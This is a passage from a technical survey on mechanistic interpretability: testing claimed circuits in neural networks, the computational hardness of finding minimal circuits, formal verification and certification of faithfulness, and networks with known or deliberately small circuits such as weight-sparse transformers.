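Sheng and Fu then tested whether a dense model and one with 75% of its weights set to zero used the same circuit. The average overlap between the models' top ten attention heads was 0.666, but most of this came from how the program ordered ties. Many of the 1,024 heads had tied scores, and the program always listed tied heads in the same order. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. The overlap between groups of connections was 0.163, barely above the 0.155 expected by chance.

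Overlap, like faithfulness, needs its own random baseline. Two random circuits that each keep a share p of the edges have an expected overlap of roughly p/(2 − p), which is 0.005 for circuits with 1% of the edges and 0.82 for circuits with 90%. In one of Sheng and Fu's checks, repeated extraction from the same model gave an overlap of nearly 0.8, but random selection gave about 0.76.

The three kinds of circuit have different nodes, so the study compares each kind only with itself. The ranking of models trained from different starting points by circuit size stayed the same whether the query and key of an attention head were one node or two, but it changed with the loss limit in the pruning graphs. Circuits of similar size can also have different components.

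An intervention gave firmer evidence than any of the overlaps. In the sparse model, Sheng and Fu ablated the components that appeared in the circuits for combined proof rules but not in the circuits for the separate rules. Accuracy on the combined tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the separate rules stayed above 99%.

### Checking an attribution graph in the original network

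A graph built from a replacement model needs one more kind of test, because the original network may work differently. A researcher can check the graph in four steps:

1. Choose a feature or supernode and write down which later features and output tokens the graph predicts will rise or fall if it changes.
2. Run the original network and add (a′ − a) · w to the MLP layer's output, where a is the feature's activation, a′ is the new value and w is its decoder vector.
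3. Let all later parts recompute, including the attention patterns that the graph treats as fixed.
4. Compare the changes with the predictions, and with the effects of equally large changes to other features active at the same tokens.

Ameisen and colleagues intervened in this way when they reversed the features for the last digits in "36+59=". Setting the criteria beforehand makes the test stricter. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes a study of rhyming by Hanna and Ameisen that set two conditions for planning: the model must represent the rhyming word before writing it, and that representation must have a causal effect on the word.

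Parekh tested the consensus subgraphs on the original models with 20 prompts. He set a random half of the residual stream vectors to zero, then restored those at the layers and token positions in the consensus. This raised the correct token's logit by 19.4 on average, compared with 1.6 when he restored other vectors at similar layers and positions. Restoring the consensus vectors raised the logit more on 17 of the 20 prompts.

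The result was weaker when he replaced the vectors with ones from another prompt instead of zeros. The average gains were 7.3 and 0.4, and the consensus did better on only 13 prompts, which is not a significant majority. Each restored vector also contains many features, so the experiment supports the locations in the graph but not its individual edges.

In circuits built from sparse autoencoder features, the error nodes, which hold the part of the activations that the features don't explain, need testing as well. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupts the model. If a circuit is faithful only while its error nodes stay intact, the named features are not sufficient.

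### A checklist for judging a claimed circuit

Failing an early step makes the later ones hard to interpret, so the order matters.

1. **Define the claim.** State the behaviour, the prompts, the nodes and edges, and whether the circuit explains one answer or a whole task.
2. **Match the test to the claim.** Ablate edges if the circuit consists of edges, respect its token positions, and justify the replacement value.
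3. **Look at the raw outputs.** Report results for the full network, the circuit and the empty circuit, with the spread across prompts and a second output measure.
4. **Compare with chance.** Test at least 100 random connected circuits of the same size.
5. **Ablate the circuit itself.** Use both noising and denoising, and look for backups that take over.
6. **Look for unnecessary edges.** Correct for the number of edges tested.
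7. **Change the prompts.** Use examples that played no part in the search, including new templates.
8. **Repeat the search.** Vary the data sample, scoring method, thresholds and, for feature graphs, the transcoder. Report the overlap alongside its random baseline and the rule for breaking ties.
9. **Intervene in the original network.** For a graph from a replacement model, write down the predicted effects first.
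10. **Limit the conclusion to what the tests cover.** Passing on a sample of prompts is not a guarantee for all inputs, which would require a formal certificate.

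## How hard it is to find the smallest circuit, and what can be guaranteed

Testing a circuit on sample prompts cannot rule out that a much smaller circuit exists or that this one fails on an untested input. Finding the smallest circuit is computationally hard in general, even in simple networks. For small networks, however, researchers can now prove that a circuit stays faithful for every input in a region, and sometimes that no smaller circuit would.

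### Hard problems and approximate answers

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Many questions about circuits are in NP. For example, running the network once is enough to check whether a given set of 20 neurons alone reproduces its output on an input. Finding such a set is much harder, since a network with only 72 components has about 4.7 × 10²¹ possible subsets.

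An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is called NP-complete.

Some NP-hard problems become manageable when one quantity k is small. With k = 10 and an input of size n = 1,000, an algorithm that takes 2ᵏ × n steps needs about a million, while one that takes nᵏ steps needs 10³⁰. Problems with an algorithm of the first kind are called fixed-parameter tractable. Other problems allow a good approximation, such as a circuit that exceeds the smallest by at most five neurons, or by at most 1%.

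### Which questions about circuits are hard

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how hard many such questions are to answer for multilayer perceptrons, treating single neurons as the parts of a circuit. Most questions have a local version, about given inputs, and a global version, about every possible input.

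| Question | Given inputs | All possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Can at most u neurons reproduce the output alone? | NP-complete | harder than NP-complete, by standard assumptions |
| Can ablating at most u neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can patching at most k neurons produce another input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do at most k neurons include a member of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
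| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs but not to another? | polynomial time | open |
| Which circuit is sufficient and has one known breaking point? | polynomial time | open |

In the first question, all other neurons are set to zero. The problem is still hard when they are instead given activations from another input, as in the patching question and most tests of faithfulness.

Finding a small sufficient circuit stays hard even if the network is shallow, has few inputs and outputs, and has small weights, and even if the circuit itself must be small. Limiting the width as well makes the problem easier, because a network that is both shallow and narrow has so few neurons that a program can try every subset.

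Approximation doesn't help much either. Adolfi and colleagues rule out efficient algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest sufficient circuit, or that can be made to come within any chosen percentage of its size. The percentage result does not by itself exclude an algorithm that stays within some fixed factor, such as twice the smallest size. They also rule out three kinds of algorithm that may occasionally fail or run slowly.

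A program can translate an NP-complete question into a satisfiability problem, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. In practice, existing solvers often handle large formulas well. This approach isn't expected to work for the global version of the first question, because even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out disagreement on every possible input.

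Checking for backups is also feasible in small groups of neurons. Testing whether an output survives the loss of any combination of neurons from a group of 15 takes at most 2¹⁵ = 32,768 runs, however large the rest of the network is.

### What worst-case hardness leaves open

ACDC runs in polynomial time, so we can't expect it to find the smallest circuit in every network. Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain why such methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or too large. That is plausible, but hardness is not the only explanation, because ACDC also misses the smallest circuit in the example network, where checking all 256 sets of edges is easy.

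A hardness result means that every efficient algorithm fails on some networks, but those networks may not resemble trained ones. Adolfi and colleagues accept that training could produce a structure that makes the search easier, but think the evidence so far is against it. Some of their proofs also use networks with binary outputs, which a circuit must match exactly. These proofs leave open whether allowing a small difference in output makes the search easier. Their results do apply to searches for individual neurons in transformers, since transformers contain MLP layers.

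*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives an example of useful structure, though in a system's inputs rather than its internal parts. In general, checking whether a system's decisions survive the removal of one input is about as hard as an NP-complete problem. But an exact answer was possible for one classifier of handwritten digits, a decision tree that reads 16 image blocks with four possible values each. The tree divides the 4.3 billion possible images into regions with one prediction each, so a program can compare regions instead of images.

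Eleven blocks were enough to preserve every prediction on 510 held-out images, but the minimum for all possible images was 15. A minimum found on a sample can therefore be too small, even when the search is exact.

### Four grades of minimality

The table defines the four grades of minimality in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. In its examples, which use the example network, a circuit is faithful if its output is within 0.2 of 3.1.

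| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one part is a breaking point: removing it makes the circuit unfaithful | all eight edges |
| Locally minimal | Every single part is a breaking point | the seven edges other than x→y |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts makes the circuit unfaithful | x→c→d→y |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | x→c→d→y |

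The last two grades coincide here, but *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a Boolean network in which they differ. The network combines the outputs of six components by XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and the result equals the input x₂. One component outputs x₂, so it is a faithful circuit by itself. Two others output x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂. Together they also give x₂, but neither does alone, so they form a subset-minimal circuit twice the smallest possible size.

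Binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit in few tests. The program puts the parts in some order and deletes the first half. If the remaining circuit is faithful, it deletes more parts, and if not, it restores some. Each test halves the range that could contain the point where further deletion makes the circuit unfaithful, so GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges would need about 15 tests.

The result depends heavily on the order of the edges. In the example network, if the edges through a and b come first, followed by x→y, the search finds the chain x→c→d→y in three tests. If x→c comes first, every deletion the search tries breaks the circuit, and it returns all eight edges. Both results are quasi-minimal.

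### Why greedy deletion can stop early

A test of faithfulness is monotonic if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The ordinary test isn't monotonic, because in the example network, adding the path through a to the chain x→c→d→y makes the circuit unfaithful until the path through b is also added and cancels the effect of the path through a. This is why ACDC stopped at seven edges instead of reaching the chain.

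*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that this can happen in infinitely many networks. The simplest computes

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Removing any one of the three terms changes the output for positive x, but removing both ReLU terms leaves it unchanged.

With a monotonic test, a single greedy pass always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the result contained a smaller faithful circuit S. Then some part p of the result would lie outside S. When the search tested p, the circuit without p still contained all of S, so by monotonicity it was faithful, and the search would have deleted p.

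One way to get a monotonic test is to let each part outside the circuit take any value between its corrupted and clean values, independently of the others. The chain's output then ranges from 1 to 5.1, because a and b no longer have to cancel. The seven-edge circuit, which was four edges too large under the ordinary test, stays between 3 and 3.1 and is now the smallest that passes.

The paper's proof makes a similar assumption, that any mixture of activations from different inputs can occur together. Real networks may not satisfy it. In the example network, a and b have the same value on every input.

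### Proving faithfulness over a region of inputs

A neural network verifier tries to prove that no input in a region violates some condition on the output. It calculates upper and lower bounds on the activations layer by layer, and splits the problem into cases where the bounds are too loose. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* adapts a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, to compare a circuit with its network:

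1. Make a copy of the circuit, set everything outside it to zero, and connect it to the same input as the full network.
2. Define a region around some real images by letting every pixel change slightly.
3. Ask the verifier to prove that the two logits for the right class never differ by more than δ anywhere in the region.
4. Go through the components from the output back to the input, and delete one only if the proof still succeeds without it.

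The researchers compared this with the same greedy search using ordinary tests on the images alone. They used four networks. One classifies digits (MNIST), one everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and one traffic signs (GTSRB). The fourth, TaxiNet, helps steer a taxiing aircraft, and the condition applies to its single numerical output. The components are neurons in the digit network, and in the others they are convolutional filters, which detect local patterns. Each circuit covers the regions around three images, and the sizes and times are averages.

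| Network | Components | Size, ordinary test | Ordinary circuits that hold over the region | Size, proved | Time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

The ordinary search took less than half a second, but most of its circuits failed somewhere in the region. The proved circuits hold throughout the region and are only slightly larger. The percentages exclude the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time.

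However, the guarantee is fairly loose. The logit may differ by up to 2 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and by up to 5 on GTSRB, which can be enough to change the predicted class. The regions are also small. When each MNIST pixel could change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 31 neurons, which is too large to explain much.

They also proved circuits faithful when the components outside the circuit take activations from a whole region of inputs instead of being set to zero. On CIFAR-10, these circuits kept 65.6 of the 72 filters on average and took about 90 minutes each. On MNIST, they had 17 neurons, compared with 20 for circuits from an ordinary search with zeros, so a stronger guarantee doesn't always require a larger circuit.

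### Proving that no smaller circuit exists

With a monotonic test, one can sometimes prove that a circuit is the smallest. The method is to find blocking sets, which are groups of parts whose removal from the full network makes it unfaithful. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set.

Suppose a network needs part a and either b or c. Its smallest blocking sets are {a} and {b, c}. The smallest sets that contain at least one part from each are {a, b} and {a, c}, which are also the smallest circuits. Finding them is an NP-hard problem called minimum hitting set, but modern solvers can often solve it.

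Listing all the blocking sets is usually too slow, so the researchers checked only groups of up to three neurons in the MNIST network, which gives a lower bound on the circuit's size. In some of the 50 runs, the greedy circuit matched this bound, so it was the smallest possible. Each group needs its own proof. The MNIST network's 31 neurons form 4,991 such groups, while GPT-2 small's edges form more than five trillion.

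### Certified Circuits

Verification takes the images as given, but as repeated searches on resampled data have shown, a different dataset can produce a different circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this with a method that can be used with any search algorithm:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with probability p, and run the search on what remains.
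2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each part appears in the circuit.
3. Include a part if its true rate of selection is above a threshold τ, such as 95%, with high statistical confidence. Exclude it if its rate of rejection is above τ. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

The decisions are guaranteed for any dataset that differs from the original by at most r added, removed or replaced examples, where

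r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. To derive the formula, suppose someone changes r examples. With probability pʳ, a run deletes all of them and is the same as before. The part's selection rate can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ, and it stays above one half as long as pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, this gives r = 1.

The argument proves that a part certified as in the circuit won't become certified as out. This is slightly weaker than the paper's theorem, which states that the certified decision itself stays the same. Suppose the search always selects a part, but replacing one example makes it reject the part whenever the new example is present. With p = 0.6, the new example is present in 40% of runs, so the selection rate falls from 100% to 60%. Most runs still select the part, but a new certification with a 95% threshold would abstain.

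Anani and colleagues applied the method to EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, with 100 prompts per task. For Mary-and-John sentences, the certified circuit kept 12.9% of the edges, compared with 30% for ordinary EAP-IG, and both circuits always gave the right name. For a version of the greater-than task, the certified circuit kept 1% and the ordinary one 4%. With caching, 1,000 runs took only about 2.4 times as much computation as a single run.

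The greater-than circuit has a certified radius of 50, half the size of the dataset. This required p = 0.99, so a run kept only one prompt on average. The certified edges are therefore those that EAP-IG selects for almost any single prompt, which explains why changing up to 50 prompts does not affect them.

For image classifiers, the radius was only 1. The circuits kept about a third of the channels in ResNet-101 and recognised 95% of the ImageNet images of their own class, compared with 83% for larger uncertified circuits. The method left neurons that responded to hands and wrists out of the circuit for digital watches. But the accuracy tests used only images of each circuit's own class, so a circuit that named that class for every image would score 100%. On one set of difficult images, certified circuits scored 94% while the full network scored 7%, so the circuits don't reproduce the network's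 behaviour.

Stability also doesn't imply faithfulness. If a search makes the same mistake on every sample, the method certifies the mistake. For instance, EAP would consistently give a score of zero to an edge into a saturated unit such as min(z, 1), and the method would certify that the edge is outside the circuit.

### How far this is from large language models

Tan and colleagues note that proof-based methods work only on small models so far. The main obstacle for a greedy search is that each proof becomes much harder as the network grows, and transformers remain a major challenge for verifiers. The number of proofs is a smaller obstacle, since 32,000 edges would take roughly a week at the digit network's rate of about 20 seconds per component.

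*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) comes closest, with a circuit that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. Somani trained a model the size of GPT-2 small with simpler attention and activation functions, removed its normalisation steps, and replaced attention heads with short programs. The resulting circuit has three edges and passes through the first MLP layer and one of these programs.

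The proof covers 1,280 fixed prompts and took 67 seconds. The circuit chooses the right mark on all of them, and each edge is necessary for at least some. Running the circuit on every prompt would have established most of this without a solver. The proof also shows that the choice stays the same if each entry of the final residual stream vector changes by up to 0.01. Somani doesn't claim that the circuit is the smallest possible or that it describes the unmodified model. For a similar task with brackets, only a circuit with all 144 attention heads matched the model exactly.

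Certified Circuits requires no such changes to the model, because it only reruns an existing search. Anani and colleagues expect it to work on larger language models, but GPT-2 small is the only language model they tested.

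## Networks whose circuits are known or made small

Several different circuits can match a network's output, and in an ordinary language model nobody knows which one is right. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) notes that even circuits found by hand are an imperfect standard. A network with a known circuit allows a stronger test, because researchers can count how many edges the extraction method got right.

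Other researchers change a network so that its circuits become small enough to check thoroughly, but these circuits may not explain the original network.

### A network that must learn a known algorithm

In *MINAR* (2026), He, Jenne and colleagues studied a graph neural network that calculates shortest distances. Its input is a graph, such as a road map, with a length for every edge and one node marked as the source. The right method is the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which keeps an estimated distance for each node and updates it repeatedly:

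new distance of v = minimum over neighbours u of (distance of u + length of the edge from u to v)

The source starts at 0 and every other node at 1,000. Each node also counts as its own neighbour, so it can keep its current estimate. The network has two layers, each performing one update, and taking the minimum is built into both. The network only has to learn to add a distance to an edge length and pass on the result.

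Nerem and colleagues had already shown that such a network must learn Bellman–Ford if it trains on a few well-chosen small graphs with a penalty on the total size of its weights. Their theory also predicts the smallest possible circuit, which has 10 weights. The computation graph has 18,240 edges, each a single weight between two neurons.

He and colleagues compared four ways of scoring these edges: the size of the weight, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight (WeightGrad), EAP and EAP-IG. For the corrupted input, they set every edge length to zero and swapped the starting values, giving the source 1,000 and the other nodes 0.

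Their program builds the circuit by repeatedly taking the highest-scoring edge not yet included and adding the input-to-output path through it with the largest total score. Every edge in the circuit therefore lies on a complete path from input to output, and finding each path is fast because the graph has no cycles. When all scores are positive, each extra edge raises a path's total, so the rule favours long paths, unlike a shortest-path search.

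Weight size, EAP and EAP-IG led to the optimal 10-edge circuit, while WeightGrad needed 12 edges. He and colleagues then tested the 10-edge circuit on 300 graphs with up to 200 nodes, although the training graphs had at most six nodes. The loss adds up the relative errors in the distances of nodes within two steps of the source.

| What runs | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Full network | 0.0578 |
| 10-edge circuit alone | 0.0545 |
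| Network without the circuit | 21,870 |

The circuit is both sufficient and necessary, and the other 18,230 edges make the predictions very slightly worse. But this was an easy case because the penalty on weights had already removed almost everything except the algorithm, which is probably why weight size was a good enough score. The full network performed well after about 1,000 passes through the training data, when the circuit still had 73 edges. The circuit shrank to 31 edges by 2,000 passes and reached its final form by 3,000.

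Training from four other random initializations produced circuits that did the same calculation with different neurons, so circuits with low overlap can still use the same mechanism.

In a second experiment, the network also had to classify each node as reachable or unreachable from the source. It got every answer in the test set right. The extracted 11-edge circuit showed that the network multiplied its internal distance by −0.29 and added 2.65, rather than running a separate search for reachable nodes. It therefore classified nearby nodes as reachable and very distant ones as unreachable. It would mislabel a reachable node at the end of a long enough path, but no graph in the test set exposed this error.

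He and colleagues also trained a larger network on seven graph algorithms at once. Its computation graph has 99,712 edges, and nobody knows the correct circuits. The methods ranked differently on this network than in the case with known circuits. Weight size was usually the worst score, and WeightGrad often beat both EAP and EAP-IG.

### Transformers compiled from programs

The usual way to get a transformer with a known circuit is to start with a program. Tracr converts programs written in a special language into transformer weights, so the circuit follows from the code. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two of these compiled networks. One computes the proportion of x's in a text and has a true circuit of 10 edges, and the other reverses a list and has a true circuit of 15 edges. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports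 a perfect AUROC on four compiled programs.

Perfect scores on these networks are weak evidence, however. Most of the weights and activations are zero, and each network has only one task, so any active attention head is likely to be in the circuit. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained more realistic transformers to follow known circuits:

1. Assign each part of the compiled network's circuit to an attention head or MLP layer in a new transformer.
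2. Patch matching parts of both networks with activations from another input, and penalise the new transformer if its output differs from the compiled network's.
3. Patch the parts of the new transformer that have no assigned role, and penalise any change in its output.

Without the third step, parts outside the intended circuit influenced the answer. The collection contains 86 transformers, including one that follows a simplified version of the Mary-and-John circuit.

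On the 16 main models, ACDC ranked the edges best, though EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from it. Plain EAP did poorly. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in these models were very small, perhaps because they had trained the models until they matched the circuit perfectly. EAP's poor result may therefore be partly due to how they made the models. Setting parts outside the circuit to zero changed the output, but replacing them with averages did not, so even when the circuit is known, the result of testing it depends on the kind of ablation.

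Results on ordinary language models can be different. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits of the same size in trained models. In the four larger models, EAP-IG's circuits kept 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's kept 79% to 99%. The comparison favours ACDC somewhat because ACDC set the size. Still, EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to become faithful. InterpBench's models are tiny and each contains a single circuit, so they are more useful for exposing a bad method than for showing that a good one will work elsewhere.

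### Recovering the greater-than mechanism with transcoders

GPT-2 small is a real language model whose mechanism for the greater-than task is partly known. Earlier researchers had found neurons in the later MLP layers that respond to the starting year, suppress earlier years and promote later ones. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire researchers checked whether cross-layer transcoders would lead to the same account.

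They built an attribution graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and selected the features that most influenced the ten most likely answers. They then varied the starting year across about 100 prompts and recorded which years each feature promoted.

The broad outline matched. Information flowed from the "11" in the prompt to the final position, and the most influential features were often in later layers and promoted larger numbers. On ordinary text, several of these features were active just before the larger number in a sequence, including one that responded to a date in Roman numerals.

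The details matched less well:

- The strongest feature for the answer "18" mainly promoted years above 60, whatever the starting year. It promoted 62 even when the war began in 90.
- Other features were extremely narrow. One contributed only for starting years from 6 to 14, and another only for 11.
- One influential feature did the opposite of the task and promoted small numbers.
- Some features followed other patterns, such as promoting even years after odd ones or promoting multiples of five. The even-number feature was also active before the second half of pairs like "pros and cons".

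The narrow features look more like entries in a lookup table than a general comparison. Goodfire's researchers suggest that selecting features from a single prompt may have caused some of these differences, since the earlier study combined many prompts. They also measured each feature's effect on the answer in isolation, which leaves out interactions between features.

The transcoders themselves could be another cause. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a small network of logical operations with a known mechanism. The transcoders replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that produced the same output. The penalty on active features encourages this, according to a post on the same work, *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*.

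In the example network's chain x→c→d→y, a cross-layer feature for c can write d's contribution to the output as well as its own. The feature for d is then unnecessary, and dropping it lowers the penalty without changing the output. The resulting graph would give the correct output but omit d, a real step in the computation.

### Weight-sparse transformers

A different approach is to train a network whose circuits are simple from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with models trained on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They reduced the number of nonzero weights during training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

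The circuits are much more detailed than those made of attention heads. Each node is a single neuron or channel (one entry of an attention or residual stream vector), and each edge is one nonzero weight. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue some code, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark.

To extract a circuit, they give every node a mask that is either open or closed. A closed mask fixes the node at its average activation over the training data. Because a binary mask has no useful gradient, training uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead and adjusts the masks to reduce both task loss and circuit size. The usual target is a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

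Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same task loss in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing a task's circuit from the sparse model severely damaged the model's performance on that task.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit's parts have only 41 edges in total to the rest of the network, so it might be traceable even without examples of the task.

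Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and checking whether the average is above a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the signal and that unmatched brackets in a comment would raise it. Neither kind of input had been used to find the circuit, and both caused the model to make the predicted mistakes. Very long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability.

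*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in these sparse models have a recognisable role, a far larger share than in dense models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. For the same total number of weights, making a model sparser worsens its predictions, but making it larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both its predictions and its circuits. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce leading models.

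### Small circuits that misdescribe a sparse model

A sparse model can still yield a misleading circuit. Drori's *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* trained similar models on short stories and confirmed that their circuits were usually smaller. It then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she".

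The circuits for real tasks had problems too. In the full model, one attention head attended to the earlier name to choose the pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every word, and the circuit worked only because the remaining nodes were nearly inactive except on names. Pruning also changed which inputs activated other nodes. One was active on male names in the full model but on female names in the circuit.

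The clearest failure came on new prompts. Drori pruned one model on sentences about two people of opposite genders, where a circuit can choose the right pronoun by looking at either person. On sentences about two people of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun a probability of 81% on average. Many of the 77 circuits that had passed the original test gave it a probability near zero, because they had kept only the shortcut of looking at the person the pronoun didn't refer to and choosing the opposite pronoun.

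Drori set the removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages because this gave smaller circuits, but he thinks averages might have been more faithful. His results show a weakness in the pruning method but don't settle whether sparse training is a good idea. The bracket circuit is better supported, since its predictions held in the unpruned model.

### Circuit Condensation

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, starts with an existing model and changes it only slightly. The original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts an adapter, a set of small matrices added to them. The procedure starts with every edge open and repeats four steps:

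1. **Rank** the remaining edges with EAP-IG.
2. **Cut** the weakest 30%, replacing their signals with corrupted ones.
3. **Retrain** the adapter so that the circuit's predictions match the original model's.
4. **Check** the result on new examples. Accuracy may fall by at most 0.05, both for the circuit and for the adapted model with all its edges open. The adapted model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, may rise by at most 5%. If the result fails, restore the previous state and try a smaller cut.

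Senthil Kumar tested this on four tasks in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters, and ran each combination three times. The table shows how many times smaller the condensed circuits were than EAP-IG circuits in the unchanged models. The averages are geometric means, which limit the effect of extreme results.

| Task | Average reduction | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 18.2 | 316 |
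| Mary-and-John | 17.7 | 209 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 5.1 | 31 |
| Python documentation | 2.7 | 36 |

The overall average was 8.1, and the figure of 316 comes from a single run. In two of the 32 combinations of model and task, the condensed circuit was typically larger than the ordinary one.

The reduction depends on changing the weights. The same search without retraining gave circuits 7.4 times larger on average than the condensed ones. Ordinary training on the task followed by an EAP-IG search gave circuits that were still 4.7 times larger. Gradual pruning also matters. For circuits of 16 edges or fewer, cutting straight to the final size and then retraining gave a median accuracy of 0.03, compared with 0.97 for the full procedure.

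Nineteen of the circuits had at most 13 edges, few enough for Senthil Kumar to check them exactly by testing every subset, 5,952 in all. Eleven were already as small as possible, and the other eight each contained a smaller circuit that still worked. The ordinary circuits with matching accuracy had at least 68 edges, far too many for this test.

Small circuits can still have complicated internal dependencies. Senthil Kumar removed every pair of edges in 48 circuits and found at least one pair in each whose joint effect differed from the sum of the two separate effects. This was true even of circuits with three edges.

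### Does the new circuit explain the old model?

Like a replacement model, a retrained circuit can copy a network's outputs without working in the same way. Suppose training raises the weight of x→y in the example network from 0.1 to 3.1, and pruning removes the other seven edges. The one-edge circuit matches the original output for every value of x, even though that edge supplied only 3% of the output in the original network.

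Circuit Condensation partly protects against this by removing the weakest edges first. It would probably delete x→y early and end with the chain x→c→d→y. But it recalculates the edge scores after each round of retraining, so later cuts depend on the retrained network.

The condensed circuits chose the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test examples, but they were partly trained to do this. Better evidence that their outputs match the model's is that they predicted which examples it would get wrong, with a median AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.65 for ordinary circuits with the same number of edges. Senthil Kumar could make this comparison in only 11 of the 32 combinations, all involving agreement or induction.

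Condensation mostly keeps edges that already mattered in the original model. In a typical run, an ordinary EAP-IG circuit from that model contained all of the condensed circuit's edges, while a random set of edges the same size as the ordinary circuit contained 8% of them.

The most informative test used the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. Senthil Kumar changed the signal that determines which name later heads avoid, using the same edges in each version of the model, and counted how often the answer switched to the other name as predicted.

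| Where the signal changed | Answers that switched |
|---|---|
| Condensed circuit | 93% |
| Ordinary circuit of matching accuracy | 74% |
| Unmodified model | 65% |
| Random edges | 3% |

The selected edges clearly carry this signal in the unmodified model too. But the condensed circuit fits the published explanation more closely than the unmodified model does, probably because that model has other routes that keep the answer from switching. Some of the parts missing from the condensed circuit are known. It has 17 of the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified and leaves out three of the eight backup heads. An ordinary search found 25 of the 26, along with 36 heads that have no published role.

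Weight-sparse models are trained from scratch, so they are further removed from any existing model. Gao and colleagues tried to connect a sparse model to a dense one with "bridges", which translate activations between the two at every layer while the sparse model trains. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quote. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of Python should end in a colon. These experiments show that some signals correspond between the models, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit.

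A circuit from a retrained model is therefore best used as a short list of edges to test in the original model. It can show one route that is enough to produce the behaviour, but the larger circuit from the original model better shows what else contributes.
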